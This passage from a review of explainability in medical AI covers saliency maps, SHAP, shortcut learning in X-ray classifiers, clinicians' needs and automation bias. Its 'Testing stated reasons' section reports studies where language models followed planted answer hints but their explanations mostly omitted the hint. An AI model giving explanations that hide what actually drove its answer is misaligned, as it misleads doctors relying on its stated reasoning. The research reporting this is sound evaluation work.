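B first: B adds 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, then A adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

The Shapley value is a finding's average contribution, so A gets (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4 and B gets (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3. These add up to 0.7, as they should.

The averaging hides how much the findings depend on each other. On their own they add 0.2 and 0.1 to the output. The remaining 0.4 appears only when both are present, and the method gives half of it to each. Two other networks, which treat the findings quite differently, produce exactly the same Shapley values:

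| | Findings reinforce each other | Findings simply add up | Either finding nearly suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output with A alone | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Output with B alone | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Output with both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value of B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fall in output without A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
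| Fall in output without B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

If B turns out to be a laboratory error, the doctor needs the bottom row, which ranges from a large fall to none at all. The Shapley values do not contain this information. Some extensions of the method report interactions separately, but this makes the explanation much longer.

For larger numbers of features, SHAP, the usual software, approximates these values by sampling some of the combinations. Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP usually computes the output "without A" by replacing A's value with values from other patients in the training data. Every score therefore depends on who those patients were.

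### Altered images, concepts and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have had to be different for the output to change. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) applies this idea to tuberculosis films and brain-tumour scans. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images, another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves against the other. Given a diseased scan, the method produces a healthy-looking version, and subtracting one from the other gives a map of the supposed abnormality. To discourage needless changes, the method also includes a rule that converting the altered scan back should recover the original. The altered scan explains a classifier only if running the classifier on it gives a different output. Otherwise it shows how sick and healthy scans differ, which is useful but may be unrelated to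 what the classifier uses.

Concept-based methods explain a network's output in terms of concepts that a person has chosen. In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, a researcher collects some images that show a concept, such as fluid around the lung, and some that do not. The method finds the direction in a layer's activities that best separates the two sets. It then computes the share of images for which a small step in that direction would raise the score for a diagnosis. Superposition can make the result ambiguous, since the direction for fluid may overlap with the direction for something else. The method also cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test for.

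Example-based methods retrieve the stored cases that most resemble a new one, usually by comparing the network's internal activity on each scan. A doctor can see that the network treats two scans as alike, but not in what respect. The match may reflect a shared disease or the use of the same portable X-ray machine.

Given a question, sometimes with an image, a language model can also explain its own answer in ordinary language. Reasons written after the answer cannot have caused it, but reasons written before it, often called a chain of thought, could have influenced it because they become part of the model's input. It takes an experiment to find out whether they did.

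### Randomizing the network

A map that explains a trained network should change when somebody destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the new map with the original after each step.

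Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. A guided backpropagation map of a bird therefore outlines the bird whether or not the network can recognize birds.

In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But a rank correlation with the original maps that took account of plus and minus signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input image, and an image multiplied by noise still resembles the image. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily mistake one from a randomized network for a sound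 explanation.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks could do this only by memorizing, and they did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of each digit as relevant. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

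Some researchers dispute how much these failures prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task and the images. When a photograph contains a single object, even a useless map is likely to highlight it. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right one and gave visibly different maps for a random network. The original test may therefore have been too strict for that method. But passing the test is necessary, not sufficient, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), because a map can respond to every weight in the network and still mark the wrong region.

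The problem also affects object detectors, the kind of network that finds pedestrians and vehicles. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the randomization test to maps meant to explain where a detector placed the edges of a box around an object. For one detector, the maps failed the test even when all of the detector's parameters were randomized.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

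Medical researchers more often judge a map by whether it falls on the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) did this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. They trained networks to recognize ten findings on chest X-rays, including collapsed lungs, enlarged hearts and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test films. Seven saliency methods produced heat maps, which the researchers converted into outlines by keeping the brightest areas. Because experts do not agree perfectly, a separate group of radiologists also drew outlines, to give the maps a fair standard.

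The study used two measures. Intersection over union is the area that both outlines cover divided by the area that at least one covers. Two outlines of 100 squares each that share 50 squares score 50/150, or 0.33. The hit rate is the share of maps whose brightest point lies inside the radiologists' outline. The two measures can give different results. On one X-ray showing fluid around the lung, the intersection over union was only 0.078, but the map's brightest point was inside the radiologists' outline.

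Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but according to the preprint of July 2022, its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. But its overlap was better than the radiologists' for consolidation and atelectasis.

The result for support devices is the most puzzling. The network recognized them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the overlap was 0.163 and the map's brightest point fell inside the outline only 36% of the time. Tubes and wires may be too thin for Grad-CAM's coarse grid, or the network may have relied on something else, such as the general look of a film from intensive care. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the map or the network causes a poor match.

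A good match is just as ambiguous, because the radiologists marked where the disease was, while a faithful map marks what the network used. If a network recognizes a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map would mark the tube and score badly, while an unfaithful map that marked the lung would score well. Even an edge detector might overlap somewhat with the radiologists' marks if a tumour has a sharp border. And a faithful map that falls on the tumour does not show whether the network responded to the tumour's texture, its brightness or a surgical clip beside it.

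Researchers still treat plausible heat maps as evidence of how a network reasons. *LungCraft*, a 2026 study of lung cancer on CT, reports Grad-CAM maps centred on the marked tumours and takes them as confirmation that the model's attention corresponds to clinical reasoning. In *PulmoX-Net*, also from 2026, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays and found that 95% matched the expected region at least partly. This measures plausibility, and the sample included only X-rays that the network had classified correctly. The explanation can also depend on the method used. In *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a 2024 study of tuberculosis screening, two heat-map methods applied to the same network usually agreed but sometimes differed in how large and severe the abnormality appeared.

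### What attribution scores cannot settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, revised 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked what a person can infer from scores such as SHAP values. A doctor might want to know whether higher blood pressure would raise the predicted risk, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the output at all. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a network's output is just a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

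To see the difficulty, suppose a network estimates risk from blood pressure alone and outputs 0.4 for a patient at 150. With only one feature, completeness requires its score to be 0.4 minus the average output for the baseline patients. If that average is also 0.4, blood pressure gets a score of zero, whether the risk is flat around 150 or climbs steeply there. Now suppose an engineer changes the network's behaviour only for patients below 100, which lowers the average to 0.1. The score for the patient at 150 rises to 0.3, although the network behaves the same as before around 150.

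Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two behaviours near a patient, such as rising and falling risk, there are two networks that behave in those two ways and receive the same score. No rule for reading the score can tell them apart. If such a rule is judged like a medical test, its sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than guessing. The proof assumes that the networks can combine any behaviour near the patient with other behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary ReLU networks can.

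The theorem leaves open whether training produces such awkward networks in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked what the scores predicted. SHAP and integrated gradients were near chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of measurements, but every method was near chance on images. The image test seems a little unfair, since it treated single pixels as features and few people care about the effect of one pixel. The results for tables are more worrying. In a separate calculation with very simple curves, the sign of the score was wrong at least a quarter of the time.

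*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions in which features are correlated, but that scores for groups of features can. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing an exact question and answering it more directly, by running the network many times. They calculate that, for ten watermark pixels and a network whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time without any false alarms. A hospital's computer could do that many runs for one question about one film, but not for every question anyone might ask.

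### Testing stated reasons

Written rationales are easier to read than heat maps but harder to check by eye, because they can sound right even when they don't reflect how the model reached its answer. In one common test, researchers ask a model a question, ask it again with a cue that points to one answer, and check whether a model that follows the cue mentions it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical models. It cites early evidence from Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 steered models' answers with cues that the models' explanations never mentioned.

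In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, adding a line stating that a particular option was correct. All three models have since had successors. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, while the other two almost never did. The study searched for mentions using fixed patterns of words, so it may have missed some subtle ones.

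Leaving an explicit hint out of an explanation is a failure of the explanation, even if one could argue that the model is right to take a user's statement seriously. A referral letter that names a suspected disease might work like such a hint, and a doctor would want to know if the model had merely repeated the letter. An explicit hint is a crude cue, and a subtler one did not have the same effect. When the worked examples in the prompt always had B as the correct answer, the models wrongly chose B only 1–2% of the time. *MedOmni-45°* (2025) tested seven models with several kinds of manipulative prompt, and according to Afolabi and colleagues, none combined safety and performance well.

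Another kind of test removes the evidence that a model cites. Afolabi and colleagues asked the models for up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. They also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, and interpret this as a sign of rationalization after the fact. That interpretation is doubtful because they compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT, for example, got only about eight questions wrong before any removals. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models, so the removals made more right answers wrong than they corrected.

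In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) removed clinical concepts in a similar way from 150 exam questions and tested six models, most of them smaller. Only 23.3% of the concepts the models cited changed the answer when deleted. One question concerned a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, which would fit DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition. Deleting the heart defect changed the answer but deleting the jaw and palate did not, so Bolla and colleagues count the jaw and palate as decoration.

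A concept whose deletion leaves the answer unchanged may not have mattered, but it may also have mattered without being necessary. In the Shapley table, the network for which either finding nearly suffices gives the same output after losing B, although B alone would have raised the risk to 0.7. Exam questions, too, often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. This could also explain why deletions changed 21% of correct answers but 40% of wrong ones, a result that Bolla and colleagues find paradoxical. Correct answers probably come more often from easy questions with more clues than necessary, and any change to a question may alter an answer in which the model had little confidence.

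Their own data suggest that such disturbances matter. When they reworded the questions without changing the medical content, three of the six models changed their answers at least as often as when a cited concept was deleted. OpenBioLLM, the weakest model, changed its answer after 51% of rewordings and 28% of deletions. For at least those three models, we can learn little about their reasons from the deletion score. The finding that two models can agree while citing different evidence is better supported. On average, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited, so a second model's agreement is weak support for the first model's reasons.

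Researchers can also intervene on the written reasoning. *MamaReason* (2026) describes an approach by Lanham and colleagues that cuts a model's chain of thought short and asks for an answer immediately. If the answer is the same as after the full text, the rest of the text was probably unnecessary. This tests more directly than planted hints whether the text shows what the model did, but the model may still have determined its answer before writing anything and kept it throughout.

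Some researchers dispute what the hint tests measure. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites two papers that raise objections. Judging by their titles, one argues in reply that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and the other that measured faithfulness depends on the classifier that judges the text. The critics have a point, because an explanation can omit one cause and still report others correctly. How much the omission matters depends on the cause. Omitting a minor symptom may be harmless, but a detailed physiological explanation can badly mislead a doctor if the model would have given whatever answer the prompt named.

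### Why people still use them

An incomplete explanation can expose an error. In the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures they had chosen to show the wolves in snow. LIME's explanation highlighted the snow, as Murtaza recounts. Pomerleau's pictures of ALVINN's weights were also incomplete, but they still led him to discover that the network relied on roadside grass. The clinicians reviewing the maps in *PulmoX-Net* noticed attention to irrelevant artefacts in 9% of them, even though all the classifications were correct.

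A map is more useful when it points to a possible fault in the network than when it reassures people. If a map highlights a printed mark in the corner of an X-ray, an engineer can cover the mark, run the network again and see whether the score changes. The map only has to suggest where to look, so occasional errors do little harm. A map that highlights the lung offers no such obvious test, and it may persuade people to stop checking. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence that maps improve doctors' opinions of a system than that they improve doctors' decisions.

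Newer methods also do better on some of the tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient-times-input so that the outline of the original image largely disappears when the weights are random. *SUNY* (2023), a method for convolutional networks, also passes, but the evidence is a single example image. Other researchers change the network instead of the explanation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a classifier designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes, and its maps change greatly when the weights do. *MedicalPatchNet* takes a similar approach to chest X-rays. Such maps can be faithful because they are part of the calculation that produces the output, so these classifiers are closer to interpretable models than to post-hoc explanations.

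Even a perfectly faithful saliency map can only mark locations in an image, but a network may rely on a property of the whole image, such as the overall contrast of films from one hospital's scanner. The map might then faintly highlight the whole film or concentrate on the lungs, where contrast is easiest to measure, and the radiologist would have no reason to suspect that the scanner had influenced the network's output.

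## What do clinicians and patients need an explanation for?

Suppose a network gives an elderly woman's chest X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.8. Her doctor has to decide whether to believe it. The head of radiology wants to know whether scores for X-rays from a new scanner are as reliable as the rest, and the patient wants to know what is wrong with her. If the doctor sends her home despite the score and she dies, a lawyer may ask why. All of them could ask for an explanation, but they need different information, and a heat map over the right lung would not help most of them.

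### Five uses of an explanation

A doctor deciding whether to override a network's output needs to know what the network based it on and how often the network is wrong for similar patients. The basis matters partly because the doctor must combine the output with other evidence. For example, a patient's fever is a separate reason to suspect pneumonia if the network received only the chest X-ray. But if the network also received a referral letter that mentions the fever, a doctor who adds the fever to the network's score counts it twice.

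How much explanation people want depends on the decision. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, a nurse thought that a suggestion to move a patient to another bed needs less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which doctors can confuse with chronic lung disease. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that explanations are critical in poorer countries, where doctors often cannot order a confirmatory test. The need is greater there, but explanations are also riskier, because a doctor without a second test has little chance of catching one that is plausible but false.

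An explanation of one image can raise the suspicion that a model is wrong for a whole group of patients, but confirming it requires error rates for each age group, hospital and type of scanner, and a description of the training data. A single doctor rarely sees enough cases to calculate these rates, so the work falls to developers, hospitals and regulators.

To choose the next test or treatment, a doctor needs to know what is causing the illness, which may differ from what caused the model's output. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a British research group, gives the example of a system that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. Raising the blood pressure would probably lower the risk score, and the patient may need it anyway, but it would not clear the infection. A doctor who takes low blood pressure to be the cause might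 wrongly expect that raising it would remove the danger. A risk factor can also look protective. One model rated asthmatic patients as less likely to die of pneumonia because hospitals had treated them more intensively.

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says that an explanation for the patient should cover in plain language what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes the options. It should also separate the algorithm's estimate from the doctor's recommendation. This depends much more on whether 80% of patients with a pneumonia score of 0.8 have pneumonia, which a hospital can check from its records. Very little of it depends on how the network works internally.

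Finally, doctors may have to answer for a decision months or years afterwards. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, point out that physicians are, and feel, legally responsible for what happens to patients. It helps to have a record of the film, the network's version and output, any explanation on the screen and the doctor's own reasons. An explanation that an expert generates for a trial is a poor substitute, because the company may have updated the network by then, and a method such as LIME, which relies on random alterations, can give a different result each time.

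### A pneumonia classifier and three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana for testing. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays had that label, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

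The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from Mount Sinai and the NIH combined, and 0.815 on films from Indiana. More surprisingly, its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. In nearly three quarters of the pairs used to compute the combined AUC, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it came from the NIH. A network can rank these pairs correctly by recognizing the hospital. A rule that ignored the films and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

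With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network correctly cleared 71% of the pneumonia-free films in the mixture but only 23% of those from Indiana. To find 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana, it would have wrongly flagged about 2,900 films.

Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify which hospital a film came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of films from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its heat maps often marked the corner of the film, where technicians place a metal token to show left and right. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH film were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have hidden the source.

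This showed that the hospital can be identified from the films, but not that the pneumonia network used that information. An experiment with five training sets provided better evidence. Every set included 10,000 patients from each source, and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but Zech and colleagues varied how many of the pneumonia cases came from each source.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on both sources | AUC in Indiana |
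|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not help predict the disease, the network did equally well everywhere. When the hospital was a strong predictor, the network did better at the familiar hospitals and apparently worse in Indiana, though the Indiana figures are imprecise because they depend on 39 cases. The conclusion about the original network is still an inference, though a strong one, based on testing at a third hospital and changing the training data. The heat maps only helped explain how a different network recognized the source.

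Training and using a network at a single hospital might not avoid the problem. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the emergency department used another manufacturer's machines and that its films were stored with black and white reversed.

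### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed that such networks relied heavily on shortcuts. Developers had often taken the X-rays with COVID-19 from one collection and those without it from another. DeGrave and colleagues' 2020 preprint called this a "nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts, because any difference between the collections, such as the style of the lettering, predicted the diagnosis.

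The first sign of a problem was a drop in the classifier's accuracy on films from elsewhere, but the drop didn't reveal the cause. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers then used three methods to find it. Saliency maps marked the lungs on some films, but on others they marked text, arrows or the corners of the image. Generative networks transformed the films, which showed what kinds of change affected the classifier's output. The researchers also edited films by hand, which is the most direct of the three tests, though the maps helped them decide what to edit.

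These shortcuts probably harmed few patients, if any. Imaging Technology News reported that several hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", networks designed to pick up one irrelevant property of a film, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the films with COVID-19 from the others, a diagnostic network could use the same cue. The detectives succeeded on COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not on three collections that medical professionals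 had curated. Detectives can reveal shortcuts that involve properties of the whole film, which saliency maps miss, but only the kinds of shortcut their designers have thought of.

### What clinicians ask for

In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed intensive care and emergency medicine staff, who saw explanations largely as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. The staff wanted to know which measurements had influenced a prediction and when the model was likely to be wrong. In the same year, Cai and colleagues interviewed pathologists about a prostate cancer tool. The pathologists asked more about the tool as a whole. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) reports that they wanted to know how conservative or liberal its decisions were and what data it was trained on.

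More recent interviews have found a similar interest in practical information. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasized technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their usual work. Clinicians also learned about systems by experimenting with them. Anna Goldenberg, a scientist at SickKids Research Institute in Toronto, said in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* that doctors "throw some cases against the system" and then see whether they trust it. This is a reasonable way to learn about a tool, but a few familiar cases are unlikely to expose a shortcut like the one in Zech's study.

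Surveys show strong demand for explanations, but their results differ on how much explanations matter for trust. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. In *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, health professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trust, but still wanted explanations.

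Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, got a different answer by asking 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 imaginary systems. Explainability had a large effect on trust (0.63 on a standardized scale), as did a familiar interface (0.71) and agreement among the team (0.64). Stated accuracy had an effect of only 0.10. These numbers depend partly on how much the systems' stated accuracy differed. Even so, they suggest that people who rank validation first when asked directly may still respond more to an explanation than to evidence that the system works.

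*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of explanation types. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed the cases of ten real COVID-19 patients, along with two models' predictions of whether each patient should be admitted or sent home. One model was a Bayesian network, an interpretable model that shows how findings are linked by probabilities. The other was an opaque model that combines many small decision trees. Two post-hoc methods explained its predictions, one with SHAP scores and the other with a single short tree of yes-or-no questions.

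The clinicians rated SHAP highest for both clarity and usefulness. They rated the Bayesian network lowest, although it was the interpretable model and its diagram was the only one of the three explanations that showed the model itself. Infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation in 72% of cases, but emergency doctors did so in only 44% and chose the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said that the tree resembled the flowcharts they carry in their heads.

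The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although Bergomi and colleagues had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians agreed with every correct prediction, they must have agreed with at least 72% of the wrong ones. Bergomi and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, which may not have been the best one for a borderline patient. Also, no one recorded what the clinicians would have decided without the prediction.

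In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, half of the physicians trusted false AI diagnoses, whichever kind of explanation they received. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, 63 surgeons and physicians received advice about ordering blood products before surgery. They accepted it more often with a clinical explanation than with SHAP scores or no explanation. But accepting advice more often is an improvement only if the advice is good, and testing for improvement requires a trial that scores the clinicians' decisions.

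### What patients ask for

Patients may prefer a different kind of explanation than clinicians do. The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) described a study in which physicians and patient proxies, people standing in for patients, judged explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. These may appeal to patients because a statement such as "your risk would be lower if your blood pressure were lower" sounds like something they can act on. But it can also lead to the mistake in the sepsis example, since a change that lowers the score may not improve the illness. Actual patients might also answer differently from proxies.

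Many patients seem to care most about who is in charge. In *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, Vaidya (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assumed, and human oversight was what appealed to them most. In *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, Heath (2026) covers another survey, in which patients were less enthusiastic about AI for diagnosis than for administrative work. Some patients may value a doctor who has checked the output and can answer questions more than any explanation of how the network produced it.

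### Is validation enough?

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, is still uncertain. Careful testing justified their use. Theories about mechanisms have often led doctors to adopt treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that demanding explanations could harm patients if it led to the use of a less accurate system.

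Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT, made a related point to Undark by comparing neural networks with MRI scanners, which doctors use without understanding them. Her comparison is weaker than London's comparison with aspirin. Physicists and engineers know how an MRI scanner works, so it is opaque only in the sense that Müller calls shallow, whereas for a long time no expert knew how aspirin worked.

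In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma developed the case for validation into a theory of justified trust. On their view, a doctor can be justified in believing an output if the process behind it reliably produces correct results. Evidence of reliability includes validation, tests of how the system performs on altered inputs, its past record and expert judgement. They add that a reliable output does not settle what the doctor ought to do.

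Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar practical conclusion from a different argument in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They doubt that current explanation methods can justify a decision about an individual patient. A doctor looking at a heat map has to guess what the network responded to, and usually assumes it was whatever a doctor would have looked for. They recommend thorough validation instead, and see explanation methods mainly as tools for developers and auditors. The failures of saliency maps and SHAP scores in controlled tests support this view.

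One reply is that validation can miss changes in patients and equipment. Aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital, but a network's input depends on the scanner, the staff and how the hospital stores its images. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 classifier that had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a period that ended 11 months later. A good answer from London's side is to test at every hospital and keep testing. Isaac Kohane, a physician and bioinformatician at Harvard, told Undark that people should worry more about the rates of false positives and false negatives "over time". In Zech's study, validation at a third hospital, rather than an explanation, first revealed the problem.

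External testing can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues warn about this, and Zech and colleagues describe how it could happen with the chest tubes used to treat a collapsed lung. A network that recognizes the tube could do well at every hospital where the test X-rays include treated patients. In an emergency department, it might then miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Testing the network only on untreated patients would expose the fault, but someone must first suspect that it relies on the tube. An explanation method can raise that suspicion, and this use is compatible with the view of Ghassemi and colleagues.

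The other reply is that patients may be owed reasons, however accurate the system is. Often a doctor can give good reasons without explaining the network. "This test finds most cancers of this kind, and a biopsy is safe" is a reason to have a biopsy, and a patient can weigh it against her own wishes. This reason is good enough because the biopsy gives an independent answer before any irreversible treatment. A reason of this kind is much less satisfactory for the woman in Vedaldi's example, who would have to decide about a mastectomy based only on the network's track record. A patient may also want to challenge an output because it rests on a mistake, such as another person's test result in her file. To do that, she needs to know what information the network received and whether correcting it changes the output. The hospital can check this by running the network again with the right result.

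## Do explanations improve clinicians' diagnoses?

Many clinicians report that they trust a system more when it explains its advice. To test whether explanations also improve diagnoses, researchers give clinicians cases with known answers, show them an AI's advice with or without an explanation, and count the correct diagnoses. Explanations have sometimes raised accuracy by a few percentage points and sometimes made no difference. They have rarely helped clinicians notice when the advice was wrong.

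### Trust, accuracy and reliance

Automation bias, or relying too heavily on a machine, can lead a radiologist to accept a false diagnosis from the software or to stop searching a scan because the software has flagged nothing. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, and a doctor can report high trust in a system but still overrule it on the next case.

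Accuracy can also be misleading, because it may rise simply because doctors defer to the system more often. In the invented example below, a doctor makes yes-or-no diagnoses with a system's advice, so rejecting the advice is right exactly when the advice is wrong.

| | Advice alone | Advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 60% | 80% |
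| Doctor's accuracy if 80% of advice is correct | 72% | 76% |
| Doctor's accuracy if 60% of advice is correct | 64% | 62% |

With the explanation, the doctor accepts more of both the good and the bad advice. When the system is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises from (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.72 to (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.76, even though the doctor is worse at telling good advice from bad. At a hospital where the system is right only 60% of the time, the same explanation lowers accuracy. A system's accuracy can drop like this at a new hospital, as the pneumonia network's did on films from Indiana.

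Researchers therefore have to include wrong advice in an experiment and report separately how clinicians responded to it. They also need to compare these responses with unaided diagnoses, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone.

### A deliberately biased model

In one of the larger experiments of this kind, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues studied 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

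Two of the nine vignettes came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy, which was 73.0%. Six others came with a model's predictions, three from a sound model and three from a systematically biased one. The study randomly assigned participants to see either the predictions alone (231 people) or the predictions with image-based explanations (226 people). The table shows the change from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

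| | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
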